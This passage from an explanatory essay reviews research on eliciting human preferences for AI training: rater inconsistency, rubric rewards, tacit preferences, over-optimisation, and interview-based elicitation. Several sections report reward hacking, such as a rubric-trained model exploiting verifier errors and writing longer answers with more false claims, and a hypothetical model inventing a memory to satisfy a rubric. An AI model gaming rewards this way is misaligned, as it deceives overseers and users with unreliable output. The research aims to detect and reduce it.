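None of these would catch a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer meant "informative". To find such differences, developers need to compare groups of raters or interview raters about what they think the words mean.

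In the researchers' example, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings adds only $250 to the original $5,000 cost. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to spot someone who answers at random but not to rank the other raters. If a rater chooses the same one of two options on 15 of 20 repeats, the 95% confidence interval for her true consistency runs from about 53% to 89%.

### Removing the inconsistent raters

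Ghafouri and colleagues also report that raters' consistency affects safety judgments. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. For 18.6% of the prompts, leaving out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. The more consistent half of the raters also rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average.

But PluriHarms has no repeated items, so this filter measured how much each person's ratings varied among prompts on the same theme, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. Suppose five prompts about privacy range from a general question about school records to a request for a particular child's address. A rater who gives them all 90 looks much more consistent than one who gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, though the second rater may just be distinguishing mild requests from serious ones.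 The filter may have removed discerning raters along with careless ones.

The verdicts came from simulated panels of five raters. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels drawn from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels drawn from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. The 18.6% may combine both sets of flips. Panels drawn from a random half would presumably flip some close verdicts too, but the researchers don't report how many. This is good evidence that a small panel's verdict depends on who sits on it, but weaker evidence that the consistent raters' verdicts are better. The researchers say it is still unknown whether filtering raters this way improves a reward model.

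Ghafouri and colleagues note that averaging over many ratings removes random inconsistencies but may leave systematic ones, and their data include an example of each. Two PluriHarms prompts are differently worded requests for ways to find security weaknesses in an app. About 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart, but the average scores were 48 and 49. Two other prompts are requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls. About 24% of raters scored those more than 30 points apart, and the average scores were 80 and 65.

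Individual raters were about equally inconsistent in both cases, but a larger panel would help only with the app. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 100 raters has a standard error of 2, but a 15-point shift caused by the wording stays at 15. Part of the reactor gap could reflect a real judgment, though, because one prompt is about ignoring alarms and the other is about suppressing automatic shutdown, which people may not consider equally dangerous.

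Ghafouri and colleagues expect many comparisons to rest on stable preferences, so they don't conclude that developers should abandon RLHF. Even an unstable choice can be informative, since someone who picks A in three-quarters of contexts has a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn. Developers who can repeat only some comparisons would therefore do best to repeat those on contested questions, such as whether a response is harmful or politically neutral.

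## Training on written criteria

Developers can also rely less on individual raters by writing down what a good response contains and having an AI model check for it. Written criteria are easier to apply consistently, but they cover only what people can put into words. Training on them is therefore the closest real counterpart to the worry that a feedback loop ends up matching what the person described instead of what they wanted.

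### How criteria become a reward

A constitution, in AI training, is a list of general principles for a model, such as being honest. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, an AI model uses the principles to judge which of two responses is better, and its judgments take the place of human choices. Rubrics apply the same idea to particular prompts. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual procedure. Each prompt has its own list of weighted criteria, and a language model called the verifier decides whether a response meets each one. Training then favours responses with a high reward, where

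reward = (weights of good features present + weights of faults avoided) / (sum of all weights).

Suppose the rubric for a letter of condolence gives 3 points for naming the dead man, 4 for a specific memory of him, 2 for an offer of help and 1 for avoiding clichés. A letter that does everything except share a memory gets 6 points out of 10, for a reward of 0.6. If the model makes up a memory, the reward rises to 1, because no criterion requires the memory to be true.

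Rubrics have advantages over a reward model trained on people's choices. *CDRRM* (2026) argues that an opaque reward model is prone to exploitation, whereas developers can read a rubric and see what it rewards. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) adds that a single overall choice doesn't show which quality the rater based it on. If a rater picks a letter that is both warmer and longer than the other, the reward model may learn to favour length even if she chose the letter for its warmth. A rubric can score warmth and length separately.

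Developers can also work backwards from people's choices to a rubric. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a model writes criteria that might explain a person's choice, and a verifier checks whether they lead to the same choice. The system revises or discards those that don't, but criteria that match the choice by coincidence still pass. For example, a rubric that rewards length would pass whenever the person's preferred response happened to be longer.

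### How much of a preference fits into criteria

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues estimated what written criteria leave out. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments from seven fields: mathematics, programming, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgments were decisions people had already made, such as a conference accepting a paper or Reddit users voting on a joke, rather than new ratings. The researchers set up 42 prediction tasks and could compare all the necessary methods on 28.

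They built three kinds of predictor.

1. The first uses only programs. For a change to some software, a program can check whether tests that used to fail now pass.
2. The second adds rubrics. An AI judge scores each text on criteria such as whether a story's tension keeps the reader going, and another model learns how much weight each score deserves.
3. The third, the full model, is a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, trained on the texts themselves and what happened to them. It can use the rubric scores too, but it can also pick up patterns that nobody has described.

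Some of the criteria came from published guidance, and language models proposed others after examining texts that the existing criteria had misjudged. "Articulable" here therefore refers to criteria found in the guidance or generated by the models, which may cover more or less than a particular person could put into words.

The researchers measured each predictor by its AUC. Given one text that succeeded and one that didn't, the AUC is the probability that the predictor ranks the successful one higher, so guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. The articulability gap is the share of the full model's success, beyond guessing, that the criteria can't match:

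gap = (AUC of full model − AUC of criteria) / (AUC of full model − 0.5).

One task was to predict which stories got many votes on a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to prompts. The full model had an AUC of 0.792 and the criteria had 0.665. As a share of the full model's improvement over chance, the gap is (0.792 − 0.665)/(0.792 − 0.5), or 43%. This share is very different for other tasks.

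| What the predictors had to predict | Programs | Programs and rubrics | Full model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for a story | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 43% |
| Citations of a research paper | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 42% |
| Votes for a mathematics answer | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 26% |
| Votes for a joke | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 15% |
| Whether an agency responds to a public comment | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 12% |
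| Which programming answer wins a reward | 0.739 | 0.787 | 0.811 | 8% |
| Whether a news story makes the homepage | 0.643 | 0.729 | 0.740 | 5% |

Spangher and colleagues estimate the articulable share at 85% or more in programming, mathematics, law and journalism, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and academic review. Individual tasks can fall well below their field's figure, as the votes for mathematics answers do. These figures are shares of what the full model can predict, which may be only a small part of what people care about. If the full model predicts people's decisions poorly, criteria that capture 85% of its predictive power still explain few of those decisions.

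The gap tended to be larger when more people had contributed to the judgment (a correlation of 0.46 across the 28 tasks). Votes and citations were the hardest to reduce to criteria, and experts' selections were the easiest. The researchers connect this with the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, norms that a group shares but can't fully write down. The correlation still leaves most of the variation between tasks unexplained.

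### Is the remainder really tacit?

The gap includes anything the criteria missed, for any reason. Spangher and colleagues don't claim that it measures tacit knowledge, and they tested many mundane alternative explanations.

Adding more criteria didn't close the gap. For the stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve levelled off at about 0.668. They estimate that an ideal judge would add at most about 0.03 on any task, and better instructions for the judge at most 0.05. More complicated ways of combining the scores made almost no difference. The full model's memory of popular texts from its original training doesn't explain the gap either, since the gap was about the same for texts that appeared too late to be included in that training.

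Some of the missing criteria are easy to name but hard to apply. Two people who read texts that the criteria had misjudged often mentioned clear writing, a twist or novelty. A judge that reads one joke at a time has no information about how often the joke has been told. When the researchers asked the judge whether regular readers would find a joke cheap or overused, it answered yes for 99% of them. The criteria also tended to overrate claims of novelty. Among rejected papers that the criteria had overrated, 39% used the word "novel", compared with 28% of similar rejected papers that they had judged correctly.

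Other tests suggest that part of the gap comes from irrelevant cues, such as formatting, rather than taste. When the researchers removed everything they could trace to such cues from the full model's predictions, its AUC stayed above that of the criteria on only three of 13 tasks. This correction is harsh, because a long story may also be a good one, and removing the effect of length then removes some of the effect of quality.

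For stories, one of the three tasks, timing is another problem. When a story was posted, including its place in the thread, predicted votes with an AUC of 0.829, better than the full model did. Allowing for timing reduced the difference between the full model and the criteria from 0.097 to 0.037 in one analysis, and by about 30% in another. The full model may have partly learned to spot stories that appeared early, when more readers were around to vote.

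In one test, the researchers trained a new model on 60-word descriptions of the stories instead of the full text. An AI model wrote the descriptions without knowing the votes. The new model's AUC was 0.771, compared with 0.802 for a model trained on the same number of full stories, so the descriptions kept 77% of the full stories' advantage over the criteria. In a smaller test, removing all praise and criticism from the descriptions made little difference.

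Most of what the criteria missed about a story could be put into words. But nobody had written down the rule for judging a story, and the model still had to learn from thousands of votes which plots readers like. Similarly, someone might describe a letter she loves in detail and still be unable to say what makes it better than another.

The judge predicted citations much better when the researchers asked about them directly, without the criteria. Its AUC was 0.835, compared with 0.724 for all the criteria together. The judge may have recognised some famous papers, but the rubric may also have excluded information that it could use to predict citations.

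Part of the full model's advantage over the written criteria comes from tastes that change over time. A full model trained on jokes up to 2018 lost nearly all of that advantage on jokes from the next two years. But a model trained on conference papers from earlier years kept most of its advantage on later papers.

Another objection is that a crowd's votes don't show what one person wants. The study treats personal taste as noise, so it can't show how much a single user leaves unsaid. On a mathematics site where people offer rewards for good answers, the full model's advantage was about the same whether or not its training data included other decisions by the person offering the reward, so it had apparently learned what such people have in common. Since the gap tends to grow with the number of judges, the figures for votes and citations may overstate the problem for someone correcting her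 own letter.

The models were also small by current standards, so the measured gap could be too large or too small. The criteria predicted story votes with an AUC of 0.619 using an 8-billion-parameter judge and 0.660 using a 31-billion-parameter judge. A much stronger judge might narrow the gap further, although the researchers estimated that even an ideal one would add little. But the full model was still improving as it trained on more stories, which would widen the gap.

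### Picking a winner by rubric

The gap matters for training if it changes which response ranks first. Spangher and colleagues tested this on groups of competing texts, such as stories written for the same prompt. Each predictor picked one text from each group, and the researchers checked whether people had also favoured it.

| Task | Groups | Random pick | Criteria's pick | Full model's pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
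| Votes for a story | 523 | 54% | 67% | 73% |
| Accepted mathematics answer | 992 | 42% | 50% | 57% |
| Accepted software change | 202 | 81% | 91% | 91% |

When the full model and the criteria disagreed about which of two papers had done better on citations, the full model was right 4.4 times as often. This is the most striking selection result, but it isn't separate evidence from the AUC. The papers weren't in natural groups, so the researchers compared all possible pairs, which the AUC already does. The stories were in natural groups, and there the full model was right in 101 disagreements and the criteria in 69. Choosing by the criteria was still better than choosing at random in all three tasks in the table.

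Spangher and colleagues also make the stronger claim that emphasising written criteria loses unstated preferences, while the reverse doesn't happen. To test it, they had three language models write texts for each prompt under six instructions, such as writing casually or in a literary style. They mixed these with texts that people had written for the same prompt and had both predictors rank the whole pool. They then checked where each predictor's top-ranked text came in the other's ranking, on a scale from 0 (bottom) to 1 (top).

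According to the main text, the full model's top-ranked item places at 0.7 in the criteria's ranking, and the criteria's top-ranked item places at 0.6 in the full model's. But the detailed results, from 852 pools of stories, jokes and mathematics answers, give 0.71 and 0.69. This difference of about 0.02 is barely distinguishable from chance, and for mathematics it was slightly reversed.

In one pool of 22 stories about a necromancer, the criteria ranked highest a scene between a master and an apprentice, with plenty of dialogue and rising tension, while the full model ranked highest a first-person account with a distinctive voice and no dialogue. Each ranked the other's top story around tenth. The two reward different things, but nobody asked readers which story they preferred.

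The experiment is weak evidence that criteria push out tacit preferences. A random pick would be at about 0.5, so the criteria's top pick was usually one that the full model also rated well. In the larger set of story pools, the criteria's top pick was human-written 74% of the time, compared with 55% for the full model's. If readers prefer stories by people, the criteria's picks may have been better. The researchers didn't vary the emphasis on the criteria, and they leave a training run to future work.

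### When a higher score means a worse response

Picking the best of about twenty texts optimises only weakly for a score. Training optimises more strongly, because it changes the model over thousands of steps towards whatever scores highly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which raising the score lowers the true quality.

Suppose a letter with n kind remarks is worth 6n − n² to the person who receives it. One remark is worth 5, two are worth 8 and three are worth 9, but four are worth only 8 and six are worth nothing. If raters have seen only letters with one to three remarks, a reward model can reasonably learn that more remarks are better. Training on its scores improves the letters until they have three remarks, then makes them worse while the score keeps rising.

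Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people about every response would take too long, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained a smaller reward model on its choices, then used that model to train the language model. The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller reward model's score kept rising. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is much larger because real preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture completely. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduce the problem but don't remove it.

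Written criteria don't prevent this drift either. Mahmoud and colleagues used rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, and found that it exploited both the verifier's mistakes and the rubrics' omissions.

Three stronger AI models checked for the verifier's mistakes on criteria that the trained model had only recently begun to satisfy. With GPT-4o-mini, a cheap verifier, all three rejected 39% of these new successes on medical questions early in training and 65% by the end. With a better verifier, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was to accept an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, such as one that gave a drug's dose but not the required warning.

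The omissions were harder to fix. When the three strong models used the rubric to compare medical answers, they preferred the model trained with the better verifier on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original, untrained version on 78.4%. They also rated several qualities separately from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
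| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while only about 9% rewarded being correct or leaving out unwanted content. Listing what an answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were false.

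This is drift, because the reward rose while the answers got worse. The qualities that were lost are easy to state rather than tacit, since anyone can say that an answer should be true and not too long. But the rubrics gave them too little weight, and checking whether a claim is true takes more knowledge than checking whether the answer includes it. A feedback loop can therefore miss even what people can easily say they want, if the criteria leave some of it out.

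AI models made all the comparisons, and they may dislike length more than users do. People in the PRISM study gave higher ratings to longer answers, though those answers were only about 50 words long. The drop in factual correctness is still hard to explain as a difference in taste. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only once in each condition, and they didn't test whether rebalancing the rubrics would solve the problem.

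### What repeated rounds do

If over-optimisation happens because raters never saw the new kind of response, showing it to them should help. In the letter example, raters who saw letters with five or six kind remarks would reject them, and the next reward model would learn to stop rewarding extra remarks sooner. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* over four rounds of RLHF, with a gold model instead of raters and 1,000 instructions per round.

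Developers usually try to stop the language model from straying too far from its starting point by subtracting a penalty:

adjusted score = score − β × log(new probability of the response / original probability).

Wolf and colleagues set β to 0.0001. A response that had become a million times more likely would lose only about 0.001 points, so the penalty did little to stop the model from exploiting the reward.

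After a single round, the true score collapsed once the language model had moved far enough from where it started, but it stayed positive at the same distance after four rounds that each restarted from the original model. The later reward models were closer to the gold model, so the language model had less to exploit. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained in the fourth.

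The best results came from training each reward model on the comparisons from all the rounds so far and starting again from the original language model. When the researchers instead continued from the latest language model, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its average true score didn't get above zero in the third or fourth round. Continuing from an earlier round's model could preserve its mistakes. Some users of image generators similarly learned to return to an earlier picture when theirs went wrong.

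So repeated feedback doesn't have to cause drift, and fresh judgments of the latest output can reduce it. But Wolf and colleagues used an ideal rater, a gold model that had a fixed target and judged whole responses without having to explain anything. The experiment tests only whether new feedback can correct an exploited reward model, not what happens when the rater is unsure or can't express part of what she wants. The language model was also small, with 410 million parameters.

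Researchers have begun to update rubrics as well. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that training on rubrics produced the same rise and fall in quality on tasks unlike the training ones. To counter this, it hides a random selection of the criteria at each step so that the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training begins. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the rubric during training in response to what the model writes. It also addresses a verifier error. When researchers tested the verifier by deleting content from answers, it sometimes still gave credit for the missing content.

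These methods can make a rubric harder to exploit. Revising the criteria can also add ones that nobody wrote, as long as something in the responses reveals what is missing, whereas hiding them can't. For instance, a revised rubric might require the memory in the condolence letter to be true, but the verifier couldn't check that without help from the man who wanted the letter.

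## Interviews, comparisons and examples as ways of asking

A system that writes a letter of condolence can't verify a memory of the dead man on its own, but it can ask the person it is writing for. How it asks affects the information it gets, how much work the person has to do, and possibly what the person ends up wanting. Most tests of these methods measure how well a model predicts the person's later judgments, so they can't show whether the questions changed what the person wanted.

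### Letting a language model ask the questions

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, gave 388 people five minutes each to tell a system what they wanted. The tasks were recommending articles, judging when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and deciding which email addresses a website should accept. Some people wrote a paragraph about their preferences. Others answered open-ended questions, yes-or-no questions, or questions about invented borderline cases, all of which GPT-4 wrote during the session. For the article task, some people labelled existing articles instead.

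Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their answers from what they had told it. If it gave "yes" a probability of 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when the person said no. The researchers measured how much this score improved on GPT-4's score without any information about the person.

The questions led to higher final scores than the paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better in all three tasks, though the study was too small to establish this for the task about stolen bread. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing.

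In the email task, the paragraphs people wrote made GPT-4's predictions slightly less accurate than its predictions with no information about the person, although this may have been noise. One person wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" but later accepted "user@domain.edu". The rule probably covered only the addresses the person had thought of, and a question about a borderline case could have revealed the omission.

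Better questions may not be enough, even from today's models, which are far more capable than GPT-4. In *Let Me Clarify*, Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) tested Attrify, a system that turns descriptions such as "original" into small programs that score essays. It estimates how many meanings a description could have and asks for clarification when there are too many. Thirty-two people used Attrify for 15 minutes and an ordinary language-model chat with the same tools for another 15. They rated both highly for helping them express what they meant, with no significant difference between the two.

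Clarification often didn't make descriptions more precise. Attrify's estimate of vagueness rose after 46% of follow-up answers and fell after 48%. One participant first asked for strong reasoning, then added empirical evidence, credible peer-reviewed sources and the integration of findings, and the estimate rose from 39 to 62. Each addition clarified what the participant wanted but also raised new questions, such as what makes a source credible.

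People accepted about 90% of the proposed programs in both conditions. Yet 63% of the programs relied on fixed lists of words, and in a later check, 38% gave zero to more than half of the essays. Some of those zeros may be right, since few student essays cite peer-reviewed research. Still, accepting a program because its description sounds right is weak evidence that the program measures what the person meant.

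One participant complained of Attrify's "fundamental absence of taste". Another said it kept returning to facts and structure, "which isn't how I know a piece is honest". Both could apparently recognise a good essay without having a procedure, so more questions about one were unlikely to help.

### Interviews for a social media feed

In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 400 people design a feed of posts from the social network Bluesky. Everyone first wrote a description of the feed they wanted. GPT-5 then interviewed half of them about the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities of a good post, and they rated the importance of each answer. The other half read advice on similar points and then wrote a new description.

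For each description, GPT-5 filtered and ranked posts from a collection of up to 20,000. People rated the top 20 posts in each of their two feeds and said which feed they preferred.

| Source of the second feed | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written advice | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The interview did significantly better than the first description (p = 0.004), but the written advice did not. One participant had asked for sports news without naming any sports, and the first feed was mostly about soccer. When the interviewer asked which leagues, the participant listed American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts. In cases like this, an interview brings out parts of what the person wants that they could easily have described at the start but didn't think to mention.

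An earlier study of 102 people is compatible with this result, although 40% preferred the interview feed and 38% the first one. Only about half of them had an interview, so those percentages represent roughly 20 people and 19 people. Among people with a preference, these counts are compatible with 36% to 67% favouring the interview, a range that includes the 62% found in the larger study. Popowski and colleagues also improved the interviewer between the two studies.

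In both studies, the interview feeds drew more strong reactions, both positive and negative. Some people found the feeds repetitive. One Star Wars fan got fewer Star Wars posts after the interview, probably because the extra requirements diluted the main one. The interviewer couldn't see which posts were available, so it could encourage people to ask for posts that didn't exist.

The interview also seems to have made people harder to please. Both groups wrote their first descriptions in the same way, but interviewed people rated the resulting posts 0.31 lower on the scale of the researchers' statistical model. Posts from the interview feed scored 0.25 higher than posts from the first feed. Together, these estimates imply that interviewed people liked their improved feeds about as much as the other group liked their original ones.

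Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview made people think harder about what they wanted. But the first feed may have looked worse because a better one was next to it. People may also have guessed which feed came from the interview and favoured it because they had put more work into it. A cleaner test would show each person only one feed, without telling them how it was made.

### A dialogue about respect

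*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment (IRDA), which uses a conversation to build a separate reward function for each person. In the paper's first study, 21 people watched a blue figure collect apples on a small grid divided into four orchards with different owners, and taught the system what they considered respectful behaviour.

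1. The system groups recorded clips by similarity and shows the person a typical clip from each group.
2. The person says whether the blue figure behaves respectfully in each, and why.
3. A language model guesses which features the person is using and suggests others to consider.
4. The person responds, and can go back to revise the earlier answers.
5. The system asks about the clip it finds hardest to classify.
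6. A language model then uses the whole conversation to judge new clips.

For step 5, the system calculates

uncertainty = 1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|.

If the model assigns probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 to a clip, the uncertainty is 0.9. If it assigns 0.95 and 0.05, the uncertainty is 0.1, and the person's answer would probably add little.

After the dialogue, each person labelled 50 clips, and the researchers checked predictions on 20 that they hadn't used for training. In a second study, nine people did the same for dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should endanger. The comparison system used examples and explanations but no reflective dialogue. The researchers also trained small neural networks on labels alone.

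| Basis of the predictions | Accuracy, respect | Accuracy, car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Examples and explanations, no reflection | 59% | 53% |
| 30 labels from the same person | 59% | 79% |
| 30 labels from every participant, pooled | 48% | 77% |

The respect scores average the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful clips, so guessing would give 50%. Pooling everyone's labels was useless for respect because people meant different things by it. Some looked only at whether the figure stayed in its own orchard, while others combined as many as seven features. People agreed more on the car dilemmas, where most wanted to minimise casualties and follow traffic rules.

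Blair and colleagues emphasise that the dialogue needs only four to six examples, but it took about 16 minutes in the first study and 18 in the second. At the speed people labelled the 50 cases, labelling 30 would take about eight minutes in the first study and seven in the second. For the car dilemmas, labelling cases was therefore both faster and more accurate than the dialogue, though people may have labelled faster because they had just practised.

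The researchers argue that reflection helps people form preferences that weren't definite beforehand. Some participants said that the system's suggestions changed their idea of respect, but only seven of the 21 people in the first study, and one of the nine in the second, went back and revised their answers. The dialogue still improved accuracy by 12 points in the second study, so much of that gain probably came from people explaining views they already held. Blair and colleagues also note that the dialogue helped when opinions stayed fixed.

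### The work of comparing

Comparisons require little explanation, but a system may need hundreds of them, which is a serious problem for people who tire easily. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) asked ten adults with paralysis how a kitchen robot should behave. The participants watched videos of the robot fetching objects, then said how fast it should move, how far it should stay from them and how often it should announce what it was doing. Each person tried three methods in varying order.

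A questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average, and spoken or typed comments took 6 minutes 16 seconds. The researchers stopped the pairwise comparisons after 30 minutes, when participants had completed about 41 of 153. At that speed, all 153 would have taken nearly two hours. Participants rated the comparisons as more demanding than the comments on every measure of workload.

Comparing was particularly laborious in this test, however, because the researchers aimed to cover every pair. Eighteen options make 153 pairs, but a knockout contest can find the best one in 17 comparisons if the person's choices are consistent. The researchers wanted to allow for inconsistent choices, which a knockout would miss. Their result is a good reason not to ask tired people to compare every pair, but it doesn't show that all comparisons are too much work.

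The comments ranged from 4 to 226 words. A language model interpreted them using a framework from occupational therapy, then turned them into rules, such as keeping a greater distance when approaching the person's side. Participants mostly approved of the rules, and three occupational therapists judged the rules safe and consistent with what people had said.

If someone left a preference out of their comments and didn't notice it was missing from the rules, neither check would find it. Shankar and colleagues also didn't compare the robot behaviour each method would produce, partly because nobody finished the pairwise task. They showed that commenting is much less work than exhaustive comparison, but not that comments capture people's preferences more accurately.

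Getting more information from each comparison can also reduce the work. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lets people compare groups of video clips. The software arranges clips of a simulated robot in a circular chart with similar movements close together. The user selects two groups, removes any clips that don't belong, and says which group is closer to the desired behaviour. The software turns that judgment into pairs for training. A choice between groups of eight and five clips gives eight pairs, enough to use every clip at least once. Using all 40 possible pairs often led to worse robot behaviour.

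Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning used this method and ordinary pairwise comparison for 21 minutes each. They were told that the goal was for a one-legged robot to move to the right, with height as a tiebreaker. The researchers also had a formula for the true reward, so they could count mistakes.

| Measure | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs collected | baseline | 86.7% more |
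| Pairs that contradicted the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average true reward of the trained robot | 648 | 1,043 |

The group method did better for seven of the ten participants, but the difference in final reward wasn't statistically significant. The 86.7% also overstates how much more people told the system, because one judgment about two groups can produce several pairs. When simulated users were given the same number of pairs under each method, the advantage of choosing groups from the chart shrank and was no longer significant. Participants found the chart useful but harder to use than simple pairs.

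Because the participants knew the goal, the experiment couldn't test whether the method conveys a tacit preference. Kompatscher and colleagues also taught the robot a double backflip in 34 minutes with 1,032 training pairs. They had no formula for a backflip but could easily recognise one. The same approach might work for the rhythm of a letter, although reading eight letters would take longer than glancing at eight short clips.

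### Choosing an example and naming the reason

Comparisons and words can also supplement each other, since words can supply the reason that a choice leaves out. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, ask which of two mushrooms a person prefers, which value of each feature they prefer, and which features mattered to the choice. The reward model learns from both kinds of answer by minimising

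loss = (1 − β) × error on whole examples + β × error on features,

where β sets how much weight the feature answers get.

The method also uses what people leave out. Suppose a woman picks mushroom A over mushroom B and mentions only the colour. The system assumes that shape, size and weight didn't matter, and that she would still choose the mushroom with A's colour if the two swapped any of those features. There are seven ways to swap one or more of the three, so a single answer produces seven extra comparisons for training.

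In simulated tasks, this combination learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than whole choices alone. A user study found that the extra questions didn't significantly increase effort. But the model assumes that a mushroom's value is a weighted sum of its features' values. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some preferences don't work this way. For example, a person may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about the colour or bounciness of balls in general.

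The assumption about unmentioned features is riskier when people lack words for what they notice. Eyewitnesses can often recognise a face even if they never mentioned its nose. If a witness chose one face over another and mentioned only the hair, the system would swap the noses and record that her choice stayed the same. These extra comparisons would teach the model that noses don't matter. A developer could easily check the assumption by showing people a few of the swapped pairs and asking them to choose again.

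### Teaching people to answer as the algorithm expects

A system can also misinterpret a comparison because it is based on a wrong assumption about how people compare things. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this by changing how people answer. In their task, a vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. People watch two short clips of the vehicle and say which path they prefer.

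Most RLHF methods assume that people favour the clip that earns more points, which the researchers call its partial return. People might instead judge how good the vehicle's decisions were. The measure for this is regret, the number of points that the decisions cost compared with the best possible ones. In a task without chance events,

regret = best total from the start − (points earned in the clip + best total from where the clip ends).

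Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the goal, so the best total is 50 − 5 = 45. Clip A shows it going three moves the wrong way and picking up two coins. Clip B shows it going three moves towards the goal.

| Clip | Points earned | Best total from where it ends | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 42 | 4 |
| B | −3 | 48 | 0 |

The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that a person who judges by points will choose A about 88% of the time, and one who judges by regret about 2% of the time. If people choose B because it heads for the goal, an algorithm that assumes they are counting points may learn that they dislike coins.

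The researchers taught everyone the point values, then tried three ways of influencing their answers. They showed some people each clip's points or regret. They trained others to calculate one of these measures and use it when choosing. For a third group, they changed only the wording of the question.

Showing people the numbers and training them each made their choices fit the intended measure significantly better. Changing the question had weaker effects, significant only for some measures and settings. When the researchers trained people on one task and tested them on another, training on partial return still influenced their choices, but training on regret did not. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new task was too tiring.

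Training people to use regret helped the algorithm learn reward functions that led to near-optimal driving more often. Training them to use partial return led to comparatively poor driving, even though their answers matched the algorithm's assumption more closely. Partial return ignores where a clip ends, so people who follow it may leave out information the algorithm needs.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change how people express a preference without changing the preference itself. This fairly describes their experiment, because the points defined the target and stayed the same throughout. The training therefore helped people express that target more accurately, at least when it taught a useful measure.

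The distinction is less clear when nobody has assigned points. Suppose a company trains raters to judge an AI agent only by whether it finishes a task, though some of them may also have cared about whether it asked permission along the way. The raters' answers would become more consistent, but the data would no longer reflect that concern. After months, those raters might stop caring about permission. The company could check for this by asking the same raters for unrestricted judgments before the training and again some time later.

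This problem matters mainly for tasks with many steps. When raters compare single answers from a chatbot, the two measures make essentially the same predictions.

### Does reflection improve a preference or distort it?

Blair and colleagues believe reflection turns vague values into definite preferences. The jam and poster experiments suggest otherwise, but the students in them had to come up with reasons on their own. In IRDA, people explain their judgments of particular cases, which may keep their attention on the behaviour. They also see suggested reasons, which could help them notice what they care about or lead them to adopt someone else's idea.

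Popowski and colleagues found that participants often repeated the interviewer's suggestions, sometimes by copying and pasting them. They conclude that suggestions shape preferences, and they recommend presenting suggestions as provisional. The finished feed doesn't show whether someone copied a suggestion because she recognised it as exactly what she wanted or because she just wanted to finish the interview.

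Li and colleagues checked whether GPT-4's questions had shifted people's views. They compared how often people said yes to each test case after answering the questions with how often people did so after writing a paragraph, and found no clear difference. This makes a large shift in one direction unlikely, but individual shifts in opposite directions would cancel out. Writing a paragraph also requires reflection, so the comparison can't show what people would have said without reflecting.

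IRDA's accuracy can't settle the dispute either, because people labelled the test cases after the dialogue. If the dialogue had led someone to adopt a new definition of respect, her labels would follow that definition, and predicting them would raise the model's measured accuracy.

A better experiment would record people's choices before the dialogue, immediately afterwards and several weeks later. It would randomly assign some people to an unrelated task of the same length instead. Researchers could then compare the accuracy of a model built from the dialogue with that of a model built from the earlier choices alone, to help assess the dialogue's effect.

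| Effect of the dialogue | Choices before | Choices immediately after | Choices weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps people express an existing preference | More accurate | More accurate | More accurate |
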